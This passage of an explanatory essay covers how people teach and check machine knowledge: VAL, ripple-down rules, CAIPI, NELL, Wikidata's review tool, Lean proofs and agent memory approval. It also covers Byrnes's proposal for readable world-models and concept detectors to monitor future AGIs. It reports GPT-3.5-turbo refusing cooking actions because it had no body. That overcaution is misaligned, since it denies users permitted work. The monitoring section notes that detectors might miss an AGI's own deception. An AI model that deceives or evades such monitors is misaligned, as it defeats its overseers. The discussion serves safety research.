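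Seven participants used a version of VAL built on GPT-3.5-turbo, and five used one built on GPT-4. Users approved 82% of the matches between steps and actions with GPT-3.5-turbo and 97% with GPT-4. GPT-3.5-turbo also repeatedly refused to choose cooking actions on the grounds that it had no body, so the researchers had the program detect these refusals and scold the model for cultural insensitivity. The program did this 29 times during the study, always with GPT-3.5-turbo. Today's models are much better than GPT-4, so these error rates are out of date.

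Better language models would not solve all the problems, because some came from participants not knowing what VAL could do. One participant asked it to edit a step in its current plan, which it could not do. Another asked whether VAL would be facing an object after moving to it, and got a confusing reply because VAL had no access to that information.

A bigger weakness is that every participant had at least "a lot" of programming experience. The study shows that programmers can teach a machine in ordinary English, but the argument for teaching is mainly about people who can't program.

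*Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning* (Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan, 2021) provides a little evidence about non-programmers. Ten people taught a "robot" in a simulated world to build walls out of coloured blocks. A researcher played the robot, following a fixed set of responses modelled on what existing systems could do. One participant was a doctoral student in English literature with no background in computing. The student taught colours and shapes from examples, tested the robot, corrected it when it failed, and finished when it built a wall of the right kind. This suggests that non-programmers are not held back by a lack of teaching skill, though a real program might have understood less than the researcher did.

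Interactive teaching could serve school and university teachers. Tutoring software that checks a student's working needs knowledge of how to solve each kind of problem, which a programmer normally has to supply. Apprentice Learner, which MacLellan helped to develop, lets a tutor's author teach it instead, by demonstrating solutions and telling it whether its own attempts are correct. The tutor then runs on the resulting knowledge. Researchers use the term machine teaching for work like this, which tries to make the teacher's job easier rather than improve the learning algorithm. Lawley and MacLellan hope people will eventually also learn tasks from VAL, in schools and in job training.

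### Adding an exception where a rule goes wrong

Teaching can also correct the reasons a system already has, as TEIRESIAS did for MYCIN. Rerunning a case after repairing a rule confirmed that MYCIN now handled that patient correctly, but it couldn't show whether another patient's diagnosis had depended on the old version of the rule.

Researchers at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, including Paul Compton, developed ripple-down rules because they had trouble maintaining an expert system for thyroid tests in the 1980s. With this method, when the system gets a case wrong, an expert adds an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer and never edits the old rule itself. The system stores the case alongside the new rule.

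A simplified example from thyroid testing shows how this works. TSH is a hormone that makes the thyroid gland work harder, and T4 is the main hormone the gland produces. Patients with an underactive thyroid often take T4 as a tablet called thyroxine.

1. If TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid. The stored case is patient A, who has high TSH and low T4 and takes no tablets.
2. Exception to rule 1: if T4 is normal, report a mildly underactive thyroid. The stored case is patient B, who has high TSH and normal T4 and takes no tablets.
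3. Exception to rule 2: if the patient takes thyroxine, report that the dose may be too low. The stored case is patient C, who has high TSH and normal T4 and takes thyroxine.

Before the pathologist wrote rule 3, the system reported a mildly underactive thyroid for patient C. The pathologist disagreed, so the system displayed patient B, whose case had led to rule 2, and prompted the pathologist for a feature that C has and B lacks. Both patients have high TSH, but only C takes thyroxine, so taking thyroxine became the condition of rule 3. The new rule therefore can't change patient B's report. It can't change patient A's either, because the system never reaches rule 3 for a patient with low T4.

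The guarantee covers only stored cases. If an earlier patient resembled C and somebody had accepted the old report, rule 3 changes that patient's report without warning. Exceptions are also local, so experts may have to repeat themselves. A patient with high TSH and low T4 who takes thyroxine still gets the report from rule 1, so the pathologist would have to add the thyroxine condition again as a second exception there.

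In return, experts can work fast. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, describes PEIRS, a system that wrote comments on blood tests at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A pathologist in training built it up to about 2,000 rules, all but the first 200 or so of them added while the hospital was already using it. PEIRS commented on about 100 reports a day, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed an information system that couldn't exchange data with it.

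Members of the PEIRS group then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. Pathologists there write their own rules after a few days' training, typically in a minute or two each. One knowledge base reached 3,000 rules in eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, a total of at most 98 hours, or just under two minutes per rule. At three rules a day, a typical rate for the interviews Quinlan described, 3,000 rules would take 1,000 working days.

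These times are so short because they exclude the harder work of reading the case and noticing what is wrong with the report. Pathologists do that work before they decide to add a rule, and would have done it anyway as part of their job. The figures also exclude training and the work of connecting the software to the laboratory's systems, which the appendix calls a major issue. They come largely from the company, in which Compton holds a small share.

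Even with those allowances, this is strong evidence that experts can maintain a large knowledge base without engineers. The largest one in use has about 16,000 rules, and the company's customers produce over 28 million patient reports a year. An expert can correct a report without understanding all 16,000 rules, because they see only the rule that fired and the case behind it. This makes editing convenient, but it also lets a ripple-down knowledge base grow well beyond what any person could read through and predict.

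The method has spread less widely than these results might suggest. In all but one of the industrial applications the appendix lists, a key person had used ripple-down rules before.

### Correcting a learned model's reasons

A neural network has no rules that an expert could attach exceptions to. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed a way to correct its reasons anyway. Their method, CAIPI, builds on active learning, in which a program picks the most informative unlabelled examples and asks a person to label them. In ordinary active learning, the person never sees the reasons for the program's predictions. CAIPI shows the person its prediction and an explanation, and lets them correct both.

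The explanations come from LIME, a tool that works with any classifier. To explain a prediction about an item x, LIME makes many altered copies of x, for example by deleting words from a document or covering parts of a picture. It runs the classifier f on each copy x′ and then looks for a simple model g that gives similar answers, by minimising

Σ s(x, x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

where s(x, x′) is larger for copies that are closer to x. The simple model adds up weights for the words or picture regions that are present, and LIME allows only a few of those weights to differ from zero. The explanation consists of the words or regions that have them.

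Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, give the example of a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Wolves usually appeared in snow in its training pictures. A user who sees that error can supply the right label, as in ordinary active learning. But if the classifier relies on the snow to label a real wolf correctly, the user can't fix the problem with a label, because the label is already right.

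In that case, the user marks the snow as something the classifier should have ignored. CAIPI makes several copies of the photograph, fills the snowy area of each with random content, and adds them to the training data, still labelled "wolf". The snow no longer helps to predict the label in these copies, so retraining pushes the classifier towards features of the animal.

Corrections can teach a classifier something that labels can't, as one of the experiments shows. Teso and Kersting used small coloured images and two rules. One rule was that the four corners had the same colour, and the other was that the three middle squares of the top row all had different colours. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so no number of labels could show which rule the classifier was meant to learn. Corrections worked well for steering a type of classifier that favours explanations with few features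 towards the chosen rule. They had little effect on a closely related type that spread its weights over many features.

Another experiment used 70,000 pictures of clothing, each with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing, and in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, a neural network scored 98% in training and 48% on the test. Adding one corrected copy of each training picture raised the test score to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%. However, a program corrected every training picture without a mistake. A real user would correct far fewer pictures and would miss some patches.

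Teso and Kersting also asked 17 students to watch a program learn to classify tiny black-and-white images. Each student watched three sessions with identical images and predictions. In the session without explanations, 35% believed the program had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations settled on the right squares and fell to 12% when they didn't. The students sensibly took the explanations into account, but a misleading explanation could therefore have persuaded them. LIME's explanations are approximations and can vary from one run to the next.

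Later methods avoid some of these problems. One directly penalises the network during training for relying on anything the user has marked as irrelevant, which removes the need to store extra copies. Researchers used it to stop networks from relying on irrelevant features in images of plants. Teso and colleagues report that a comparison of several such methods found none that was best on every test. They also describe EluciDebug, an email sorter that lets users see how much each word counts towards "work" or "personal" and change the amount themselves. Users understood the program better and adapted it to their needs faster. But EluciDebug's statistical model, which gives each word its own weight, is much simpler than a neural network.

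### Teaching a machine about parts

CAIPI's users can tell the classifier to ignore the snow, but not which features make an animal a wolf. In *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025) let the teacher supply that kind of knowledge too. Their system learns to recognise toy trucks by their parts. A dump truck has a dumper, a missile truck has a rocket launcher and a fire truck has a ladder. A container truck also has a dumper, but its cabin has a different shape. At the start, the system knows none of these types and recognises parts imperfectly.

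The teacher points to a truck and asks what kind it is. If the system wrongly answers "a dump truck", the teacher gives the right answer and asks why it thought so. The system might point to a part and reply that it took this for a dumper. What the teacher does next depends on the mistake:

- If the part isn't a dumper, the teacher points that out, and the system stores the part as an example of what a dumper doesn't look like.
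- If the part is a dumper, the teacher explains that container trucks have dumpers too, and that the cabins are what differ. The system adds this to its rules.
- If the system can't give a reason, the teacher states the difference between the two types as a rule.

The system classifies a truck by combining its visual impressions with its rules, which it treats as 99% reliable. Park and colleagues compared this full version with one that learned only from corrected labels and one that learned from labels and rules but couldn't explain its answers. They counted each version's mistakes over 120 trucks and averaged the counts over 30 different sequences.

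With four types of truck that differed only in their load, the full version made the fewest mistakes and the labels-only version the most. With five types and a system that initially recognised parts with only 75% accuracy, adding rules led to worse results than labels alone. The two cabins looked much alike, so the system often applied a correct rule to a part it had misidentified. When the teacher also corrected the system's explanations, the system learned to recognise parts better and again did slightly better than with labels alone. Rules helped again when part recognition started at 89% or 98%, although at 98% the benefit of also correcting explanations was no longer statistically clear.

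These results show that a true and readable rule can do harm if the system can't reliably recognise what the rule is about. Concept bottleneck models, networks designed to reach their answers through named concepts, raise the same concern. The experiment also shows that a teacher can correct both the system's recognition and its rules in one conversation. But Park and colleagues used a simulated teacher that always gave correct rules and never lost patience.

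### Teachers who are inconsistent

Real teachers are less orderly. The ten people in the wall-building study all taught the same task, but one took 46 turns of conversation and another took 223. One participant narrated the building of a wall from the first block and introduced words as they were needed, while the literature student taught the words first. Ramaraj and colleagues also recorded teachers correcting themselves. One gave an instruction and immediately said "Cancel that", and it was unclear what the robot should forget. Another defined a vertical line so confusingly that the robot couldn't follow the definition, and then demonstrated one instead.

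Most of this variation is stylistic, and a system that asks questions can handle it fairly well. Mohan and colleagues designed their agent to ask about whatever was missing, so that teachers could introduce words in any order. VAL's undo button handles many changes of mind by returning both the game and VAL's knowledge to their state at the previous prompt.

Contradictions are harder to deal with. Ripple-down rules expose some of them, because an expert who wants a different report for a new case has to find a feature that separates it from the stored case. If there is no such feature, the expert has contradicted an earlier decision and has to reconsider. This doesn't settle what to do when two experts disagree. Teso and colleagues note that people's corrections to rules can conflict, and that systems that accept them need a way to resolve the conflicts.

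VAL has only a crude way to handle conflicting lessons. If the language model gives a new action a name that VAL already uses, VAL adds a number to the new name. Two users who explain "serve" differently could leave VAL with both "serve" and "serve2", and the language model would choose between them at the next command. CAIPI's main experiments and the toy-truck study don't test the objection, because both assume perfect teachers. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to corrections from less reliable people.

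### Lessons that stay narrow

A teacher usually explains how to handle the current situation, and the explanation may not apply to others. Lawley and MacLellan (2023), in *Interactive Learning of Hierarchical Tasks From Dialog With GPT*, describe a forerunner of VAL that asked what it meant to clean the counter. The answer was "put away the salt, please". This works if the salt is the only thing on the counter, but it is a poor general definition of cleaning one.

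The Michigan robot provides the best evidence that lessons can generalise. The command to move one thing to the right of another had 64 versions, depending on the objects and places involved, and the robot could carry out all of them after two examples. It could do this because it used models of its own actions to work out why the lesson had succeeded. This shows that the robot could apply a lesson to other objects, but all 64 versions used the same table and the same few blocks, so it is unclear how the robot would do in a different setting.

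Knowledge from people can also be broader than the cases that prompted it. IBM researchers compared several methods of cleaning up Indian street addresses, including ripple-down rules and two that learned statistically from examples. The methods did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the examples, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from all over India. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* suggests this was because the people writing the rules knew what an address should look like. The comparison dates from 2010, so it is weak evidence of how the rules would compare with a modern language model.

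Another response is to have the system flag cases that its lessons may not cover. Compton, Preston and colleagues tried a simple version with ripple-down rules in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. The system records the range of values in the cases that have followed each path through the rules, and warns when a new case falls outside that range. For example, if every patient who reached the thyroxine rule had been between 30 and 80 years old, a four-year-old would trigger a warning. A pathologist could then check the report and add an exception if necessary.

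VAL relies on the language model to decide how broadly a lesson applies, and users approved 81% of those decisions. Sometimes the model held an argument constant that should have varied, so a lesson about onions would have applied only to onions. At other times it let something vary that never would, such as the pot. Users could catch both mistakes because VAL displayed the proposed arguments and asked for approval before storing the task.

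## The case for letting machines propose and people check

VAL's users mostly approved or corrected what a language model had drafted from their explanations. People can also vet knowledge that a machine drafts without such explanations, using web pages, documents or what it learned in training.

The main argument for having machines propose rules and people check them is that judging a rule is quicker than writing one. Interviews with specialists yielded a few rules a day, but anyone who follows basketball can approve "athletes in the NBA play basketball" in a couple of seconds. The approved rule is as readable as one a person wrote from scratch. But the arrangement only works if reviewers notice the wrong drafts.

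### What a check adds

Let p be the share of a machine's proposals that are correct, c the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject, and f the share of correct proposals that they reject by mistake. The share of accepted proposals that are correct is then

p(1 − f) / [ p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c) ]

Suppose 80% of proposals are correct, and reviewers reject 70% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 100 proposals, they accept 76 of the 80 right ones and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so about 93% of what they accept is correct (76 out of 82). These rates are invented, and real ones vary a great deal.

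Review multiplies the odds that an item is correct by (1 − f)/(1 − c), which is about 3.2 here, so odds of 4 to 1 become nearly 13 to 1. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the odds unchanged. If the machine's proposals were right 57% of the time, only 81% of the items the same reviewers approved would be correct.

The formula doesn't count knowledge that the machine never proposed, or correct proposals that are still waiting for somebody to look at them.

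### NELL and the persistent cookies

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, began collecting facts from the web at Carnegie Mellon University long before today's language models. Its error rates are history, but the way its errors spread is still instructive. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, gave it an ontology of 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays which sport. Each came with 10 to 15 examples. Four programs then proposed new facts:

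- One searched two billion sentences for phrases that surround known examples, such as "mayor of X", and collected whatever else appeared in the same phrases.
- One looked for lists and tables on the web that contained known examples, and took the other entries.
- One judged names by their form. It had learned, for instance, that a name ending in "peak" is probably a mountain.
- One looked for rules that connect facts, such as the rule about the NBA and basketball.

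A fifth program selected which proposals became beliefs, NELL's term for accepted facts. It accepted a proposal if one of the other four programs gave it a confidence above 90%, or if several proposed it with lower confidence. The first two programs calculated confidence as 1 − 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of separate phrases or lists that produced the fact. Three phrases or lists gave 87.5%, too low for one program's proposal to be accepted alone, and four gave 93.75%.

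People played a very small part. After every ten rounds of reading, someone spent a few minutes reviewing the newly proposed rules and approved 92% of them, but nobody checked individual facts. One of the rejected rules would have classified any blog in the media business as a New York newspaper.

After 67 days, NELL had 242,453 beliefs. From random samples, Carlson and colleagues estimated that 90% of the beliefs from the first third of the run were correct, 71% of those from the second and 57% of those from the last. They estimated that 74% were correct overall, which leaves about 64,000 false beliefs.

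Part of the decline came from running out of easy facts, but mistakes also led to further mistakes. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. It found the word in the phrase "X are enabled in", which is about web browsers, and used that phrase to look for more baked goods. This turned up "persistent cookies", which the program that classified names by their form also accepted because the name ended in "cookies". NELL never removed a classification, so persistent cookies stayed among the baked goods.

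Carlson and colleagues concluded that people should do more, and planned to ask for 10 to 15 minutes of help a day. They suggested spending some of that time on phrases instead of facts, since a person can reject a phrase like "X are enabled in" in seconds and prevent every false belief it would have produced. The 67-day run didn't test this plan.

Their samples also suggest where a reviewer would have helped most. In the last third of the run, 96% of sampled cities were correct but none of the sampled card games were, largely because of spam from online casinos. NELL had picked up "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as a card game. A reviewer who read 25 items from each category could have turned off the card game category and kept out most or all of that period's 2,472 card game entries without reading the rest.

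### Fourteen million statements for Wikidata

On Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers edit, people have checked proposed facts one by one. When Google was retiring Freebase, its own public knowledge base, engineers converted part of it into about 14 million statements that Wikidata lacked. They loaded these into an add-on called the Primary Sources Tool. Volunteers who switched it on saw the candidates in blue on Wikidata's ordinary pages and could approve or reject each one with a click. The tool also handled facts that software had extracted from text.

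By January 2016, more than a hundred volunteers had made about 90,000 decisions. Even if each decision dealt with a different statement, they had reviewed less than 1% of the candidates. The rest were of no use to anyone who relied on Wikidata, even if most of them were correct.

Volunteers also have to decide what to accept before they click. On Barack Obama's page, the tool proposed Honolulu as his place of birth, which is true but less specific than the hospital Wikidata already listed. The proposed reference was a page on Mediamass, a site known for spoof celebrity news. The tool had separate buttons for the statement and the reference, so a volunteer could reject the reference alone, but they still had to decide whether to add the less specific statement.

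The engineers eased the backlog a little by having a bot add some simple facts, such as dates of birth, that people had already reviewed in Freebase. But only about 250,000 of the new statements came from reviewed facts, so the bot could not replace the volunteers.

### A filter that imitates reviewers

West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, automated most of the checking as well. They had GPT-3, then a leading language model, write commonsense statements about everyday events, for example that someone who spills coffee on a shirt will want to change it. They started from the events in ATOMIC, a human-written collection, and ended up with 6.5 million statements.

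Paid raters judged a sample of 3,000 statements. They accepted 78.5%, rejected 18.7%, and could not judge the rest. If the sample was representative, raters would have rejected about 1.2 million statements in the full collection. Their acceptance rate was about eight percentage points higher for a comparable collection written by people. They accepted roughly 72% of the statements from each of two smaller models that West and colleagues tried in place of GPT-3.

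West and colleagues then trained a second model, the critic, on human judgments of a tiny fraction of the statements. They used it to score the whole collection and dropped the statements that scored badly. Raters found several of the filtered versions more acceptable than the human-written collection, and the version with the strictest filter was best.

This is an elegant way to address Wikidata's backlog, but it is not fully transparent. Anyone can read the statements that remain, but the reasons for dropping the others are in the critic's learned weights, which are hard to interpret. If the raters shared a misconception, the critic probably learned it and applied it millions of times.

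Raters' approval was also a poor guide to usefulness, at least on one task. In *CAR* (2023), adding GPT-3's statements to the training of models that answer commonsense questions brought only marginal gains, even after strict filtering. Training on those statements alone was no better than training on the human-written ones. *CAR* gives noise in the machine-written collection as a possible reason. Many of the statements may also have been true but too obvious to help. The models in both studies are several generations old, so their exact scores no longer matter much.

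### Policies that become rules

Companies now use language models to turn their written policies into formal rules. Amazon Web Services offers a tool for this called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy document, a language model drafts logical rules from it, and the customer's experts review, correct and test the rules. Software can then compare a chatbot's answers with the approved rules.

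Take the policy "Full-time employees can take parental leave after one year." A model might draft this:

∀e [ FullTime(e) ∧ MonthsServed(e) ≥ 12 → Eligible(e) ]

In words, every full-time employee who has served at least 12 months is eligible. The rule doesn't exclude anybody. Under it, a part-time employee who started last week might be eligible too. Whoever wrote the policy almost certainly meant that *only* full-time employees with a year's service qualify, which requires an arrow in both directions:

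∀e [ FullTime(e) ∧ MonthsServed(e) ≥ 12 ↔ Eligible(e) ]

A personnel manager could easily approve the first version, particularly from an English paraphrase, because it sounds like the policy. An example makes the mismatch much more obvious. A program called a solver can search for situations that the rules allow and show the manager a part-timer who is eligible after one week of work. The manager can see at once that this is wrong, without reading any logic.

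Drafting also raises questions that the policy's wording leaves open, such as whether the year includes time as a contractor. The answer isn't in the document, so someone who knows how the company applies the policy has to supply it. This is much like the interviews engineers used to conduct, except that the expert starts from a complete draft and a list of odd cases.

### Approving what an agent remembers

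Many AI agents keep notes from one session to the next, and a wrong note can mislead an agent for months. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for storing these notes, with an optional approval step. In this step, when an agent proposes to add, delete or merge notes, the software shows a person a diff, a marked-up comparison of the current and proposed versions, sometimes with a reason for the change. The agent can't retrieve a new note until the person approves it, and a log records who decided and when.

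Diffs are useful because edits often do harm by removing information. Suppose an agent has the notes "Alice is allergic to peanuts" and "Alice doesn't eat peanuts", and proposes to merge them into the second. The merged note looks fine on its own, but the diff shows the word "allergic" crossed out.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) lets users edit an agent's work as well as approve or reject it. Agents summarise long sessions to save space, and a summary can leave out something the user needs. AgentClick shows the summary in a browser so that the user can edit it before the agent saves it. It also stores the reasons users give for their edits. In one demonstration, a user asked for a lighter tone and some emoji in an email to a friend, and the agent wrote its next email in the same style without further instructions, though that style may not suit every recipient. Zhuang and colleagues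 present three such walkthroughs and no controlled user study, so it isn't known whether people catch more mistakes this way.

Approving every note soon becomes a chore, so Munirathinam includes an optional setting that ends review for a type of change after the reviewer has made the same decision a certain number of times. This number has to be fairly large. If one in twenty proposals of some type is wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve ten in a row about 60% of the time, and the software would then accept later mistakes without review. Other agents, such as those in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), revise their notes and skills without human approval. The best agent in that paper passed 47.7% of the test's levels.

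### Proofs that software checks

In mathematics, software can do most of the checking. Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Without such checks, mathematicians have to take much on trust, because nobody can personally verify every result they build on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck".

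The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes, and the classification lists all the finite simple ones. The original proof takes about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The result has about 43.1 million lines. Lean has checked them, so nobody has to read them all.

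In this project machines also found errors in people's work. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show that no group is missing from the list. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the project found counterexamples to an assertion the 1986 proof depended on. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe proving it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

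People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a, b, c, n ∈ ℕ [ n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ ]

In Lean, ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would prompt someone to look again. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. If someone mistyped "n ≥ 3" as a condition that no number meets, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

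Buzzard found a milder version of this problem in the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper's claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, came with code whose headline theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code stated the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could wrongly assume that its main theorem had been checked.

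How much people have to read depends on how many definitions a theorem's statement needs. Fermat's Last Theorem needs almost none, and people had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts check. When Claude produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of it in 2026, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched Mathlib's, so people need to understand only that one-line statement.

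At the other extreme, the statement of the classification refers to 26 exceptional groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't define yet. Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of essential definitions, all written by AI, and writes on Xena that he hasn't yet met anyone who claims to have checked those groups carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, since leaving a real group off the list would have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against the opposite mistake, because a definition loose enough to cover extra groups would only make the theorem easier to prove.

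Lean's users have found ways to make this reading easier. Rute (2025), in a discussion among them, recommends a tool that takes one short file with the theorem's statement and any new definitions, and another with the full development. The tool checks that the development proves the statement without changing its meaning, so a person needs to read only the short file. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Each item in the code has a permanent tag linking it to the matching passage in the original, so a mathematician can compare the two. New definitions will keep coming, however. Many areas of mathematics still lack the building blocks for formal proofs, according to a developer quoted by Scientific American.

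Outside mathematics, reviewers have more to do. Software can check that a conclusion follows from a hospital's rules, but people have to judge what each rule means and whether it is medically sound.

### How good are the reviewers?

Developers often report how many proposals their reviewers approved, which doesn't show how many wrong ones the reviewers caught. NELL's reviewer approved 92% of the proposed rules. Perhaps 92% of the rules were right and the reviewer made no mistakes. But if only 80% were right, a reviewer who approved all of those and missed three-fifths of the wrong ones would also have approved 92%, and about one approved rule in eight would have been wrong. Carlson and colleagues don't report which was closer to the truth.

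Some wrong proposals are much harder to catch than others. Nobody would mistake the casino spam for a card game. But NELL also proposed that Southwest Airlines had offices in San Diego, which sounds reasonable because the airline flies there. The judges marked this wrong because Southwest has no corporate office in the city, which few people would know without looking it up. Current language models write so well that most of their mistakes are plausible ones like this, and good grammar is no longer evidence that a proposal is correct.

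Explanations can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 13 knowledge graph specialists, who found existing explanations of machine proposals too complex or too uninformative. The specialists strongly preferred natural-language explanations that indicate how confident the system is. Their request is reasonable, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong proposal more convincing, because people judge a program partly by its explanations, as Teso and Kersting's students did.

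Reviewers also get tired and bored. Many of VAL's users found its requests for approval tedious after a single recipe. Psychologists have found that people searching for something, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray, miss it more often when it is rare. People also tend to follow a machine's advice even when they have evidence against it, which is called automation bias. If fatigue lowered the catch rate in the earlier illustration from 70% to 30%, accuracy after review would fall from 93% to 84%, hardly better than with no review.

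As the machine improves, the same reviewing effort achieves less. Suppose 98% of its proposals are correct and reviewers now catch only 30% of the rare wrong ones, while still rejecting 5% of the right ones. For every hundred proposals they read, they would remove 0.6 errors and throw out about five correct items. People would then do better to review only the proposals where a mistake would do serious damage.

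The history of mathematics is mildly encouraging about the ability of experts to find errors when they have plenty of time. After Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a group of mathematicians found a serious gap in about two months, and he then spent a year repairing it. But published work on the classification of finite simple groups contained a false assertion for forty years. That proof is spread over 500 articles, so every reader has a reason to assume that somebody else has checked the rest. Large knowledge bases probably have the same problem.

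An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing proposals it knows are wrong with the real ones. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. The planted errors have to be as plausible as the real errors, or the estimate will be too high. Planting errors may also help to keep reviewers alert, because it makes wrong proposals less rare.

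A second reviewer can help a great deal. If the organisation accepts only proposals that two people have approved independently, and both perform as in the original illustration, it lets through 9% of wrong proposals instead of 30%. Accuracy rises from 93% to nearly 98%, although the reviewers also reject almost 10% of the right proposals. This calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. NELL's design relied on the same assumption, and persistent cookies got through because two of its programs made an error on the same word. A second language model trained on much the same text as the first may be no more independent than those programs were.

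Automatic tests take less effort than human checks where they exist. When VAL checked its own matches, it rejected 99% of the bad ones and 21% of the good ones. If 80% of all the matches were good, 99.7% of those that passed would be good, and the user would only have to answer one extra question for each good match that VAL rejected.

Chinese and British researchers used a similar arrangement for FormaTheoria, a system that had put four of the classification's key theorems into Lean by August 2026. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the system translates the literature, constructs proofs and puts its results through independent review, but stops and hands the question to a person when something is doubtful. This saves people from reading nearly a million lines of code, but they may never see a mistranslated definition that the system didn't flag.

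## Proposals for a large readable world-model as a safety tool

Cyc's assertions, VAL's task trees and an agent's skills are all meant to help a system do its job. Some AI safety researchers instead want a huge store of readable knowledge to help them find out what a powerful AI system is thinking, or prove that its actions won't cause harm. They disagree about who should write such a world-model, and in some of their plans the AI system would never use it.

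### Using Cyc to read a neural network

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that anyone with a lot of money to spend on safety could pay Cycorp to make Cyc public. People had spent more than a thousand person-years building Cyc, and all of its knowledge was readable. Byrnes thought researchers could link its terms to the parts of a trained model that represented the same things, then use those terms to interpret the model's computations. He said he was no expert on Cyc, and he didn't think it was on the way to human-level AI.

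He thought Cyc's terms had two advantages over English: they were unambiguous, and they came with millions of facts that researchers could use to test whether they had linked the right things.

One fact he mentioned was that air can pass through a screen door. Byrnes didn't spell out a procedure, but researchers might match Cyc's term for a mesh screen like this:

1. They collect passages about mesh screens, and others about phone screens, film screenings and screening for disease. They look for a pattern of activity in the model that appears with the mesh screens only.
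2. They provisionally link that pattern to Cyc's term.
3. They take Cyc's facts about mesh screens and test whether the model agrees with them. For example, they artificially strengthen the pattern while the model reads about an unnamed object, and see whether it now expects air to get through the object and flies to stay out.
4. If the model disagrees with too many of the facts, they drop the link and try another pattern.

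Suppose Cyc has 40 facts about mesh screens, but the pattern stands for a window pane. Perhaps 34 of the facts are also true of panes, since a pane also fits in a frame, lets in light and needs cleaning. Linking the pattern to mesh screens would then score 85%, and only the other six facts could show the error. Researchers would need to pick facts that separate a term from its closest neighbours, which Cyc's ontology would help them do because it records what those neighbours are.

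They would have to repeat this for hundreds of thousands of terms. Matching by the structure of the links alone would mean finding part of one enormous graph inside another, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

### Byrnes's broader programme

In January 2026 Byrnes called his old proposal "terribly outdated" and pointed readers to a broader one. He now wants researchers to build the biggest and best open, readable world-model they can. He is not particularly attached to Cyc and would use machine learning instead if it can do the job better and more cheaply.

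Byrnes worries about future artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which he expects to learn their own world-models from scratch. Those models would grow to terabytes and include ideas no human has had. He sees three ways a readable world-model could help people cope with them.

- It could be a starting point. An AGI that learns everything from scratch may be able to make dangerous plans before its developers have finished shaping what it wants. Starting it off with knowledge people can read might avoid that stage, though Byrnes isn't sure it is possible.
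- It could supply labels. Byrnes suggests training many small detectors, each of which reports whether the AGI is thinking about one particular concept. His simplest version has 30,000 of them, one for every word in the dictionary, and Cyc's finer concepts would make a better list. Programmers would use the reports for testing and monitoring, and would keep them out of the AGI's reward. He thinks it possible that even ten million detectors would add only 1% to the computing cost.
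- It could be a reference map. Researchers would dig into the AGI's world-model and match it to the readable one piece by piece, much as in the 2021 proposal.

The detectors are the most practical of these, because researchers could build them without understanding how the AGI stores its knowledge. They would still need labelled examples of every concept, and the examples might be of the wrong kind. A detector trained on videos of one person deceiving another might not detect deception by the AGI itself.

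Byrnes gives the programme three stars out of five. He thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that AGI developers wouldn't use even an excellent readable world-model, or that it would be only marginally better than a mediocre one. The second possibility weakens the case for paying people to write an excellent one, since language models can already produce a mediocre one cheaply.

### World-models for safety proofs

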